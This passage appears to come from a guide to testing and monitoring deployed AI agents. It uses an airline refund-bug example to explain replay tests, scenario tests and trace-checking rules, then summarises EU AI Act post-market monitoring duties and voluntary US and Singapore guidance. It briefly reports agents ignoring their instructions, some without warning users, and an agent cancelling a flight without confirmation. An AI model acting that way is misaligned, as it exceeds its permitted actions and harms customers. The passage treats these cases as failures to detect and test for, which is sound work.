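Suppose the airline's agent normally writes refund amounts as "1250", but about once in 300 refunds it writes "1,250". The harness reads only the part before the comma and pays the customer $1. Sixty new runs would miss the fault about 82% of the time. A replay of the saved response would show it at once. The airline can turn the failure into lasting tests as follows:

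1. Save the whole trace, including the model's exact responses, the tool results, the time and the version of every component.
2. Remove personal details, but keep the comma.
3. Write a replay test that feeds the saved response to the harness. Check that it fails on the old code and passes after the repair, then run it on every edit.
4. Write a scenario with an invented customer who is owed $1,250, and run it with the real model. Vary the amount and the wording, because the same mistake may affect other payments.
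5. Write a rule that compares each live payment with the amount the agent told the customer, and check that it flags the original trace.
6. Apply the rule to older traces to find other customers whom the airline has underpaid.

The airline needs both the replay and the scenario. The replay can't show whether the model has begun to write "$1250" or "1.250". The scenario may reveal new formats but won't necessarily produce the old one.

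Replay is less useful when the model is at fault. In 67 of the 255 bugs, the model ignored its instructions, and in 54 of those the user got no warning. If the airline's agent cancels a flight without asking for confirmation, replaying its response will reproduce the mistake every time, even if a better prompt has fixed the problem. To test the new prompt, the team needs to run the real model repeatedly. If the team has added a check to the cancellation tool, though, replay can show that the check blocks the call.

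Taxi has two good safeguards for rules like the one in step 5. A team can list known bad traces, and Taxi reports an error if the rule doesn't flag them. If no trace is relevant to the rule, the result is "skip" instead of a pass. Otherwise, if a tool's name changed and a rule about refunds could no longer find any, the rule could appear to pass every night.

A suite that gains a test after every failure also needs someone to maintain it. Anthropic found that it worked best for a dedicated team to maintain the shared testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tests.

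### Legal requirements and official guidance

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Under Article 72, reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), providers must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The monitoring system must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can tell whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements.

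The Act largely lets providers choose their methods. A 2026 amendment also removed the European Commission's duty to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, but providers still need a monitoring system and a plan.

The duty's start date is less clear. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the rules on high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

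However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology laws, records that Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems under Section A of Annex I. This appears to be because the amendment postponed the chapter containing the main requirements, and Article 72 is in a later chapter. A company that makes such a product should therefore get legal advice before assuming it can wait until 2028.

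The airline's agent is probably not high-risk, because customer service for flights is not among the uses in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendment, also states that systems intended only for user assistance, convenience or more efficient service do not perform a safety function. The agent could become high-risk if the airline used it for another purpose, such as screening job applicants.

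Official guidance in the United States and Singapore is voluntary. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers AI systems in general. It calls for monitoring a system's behaviour in use and for plans that cover user feedback, incidents and changes to the system. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is specific to agents. It advises organisations to release them gradually and to keep monitoring and testing them afterwards.
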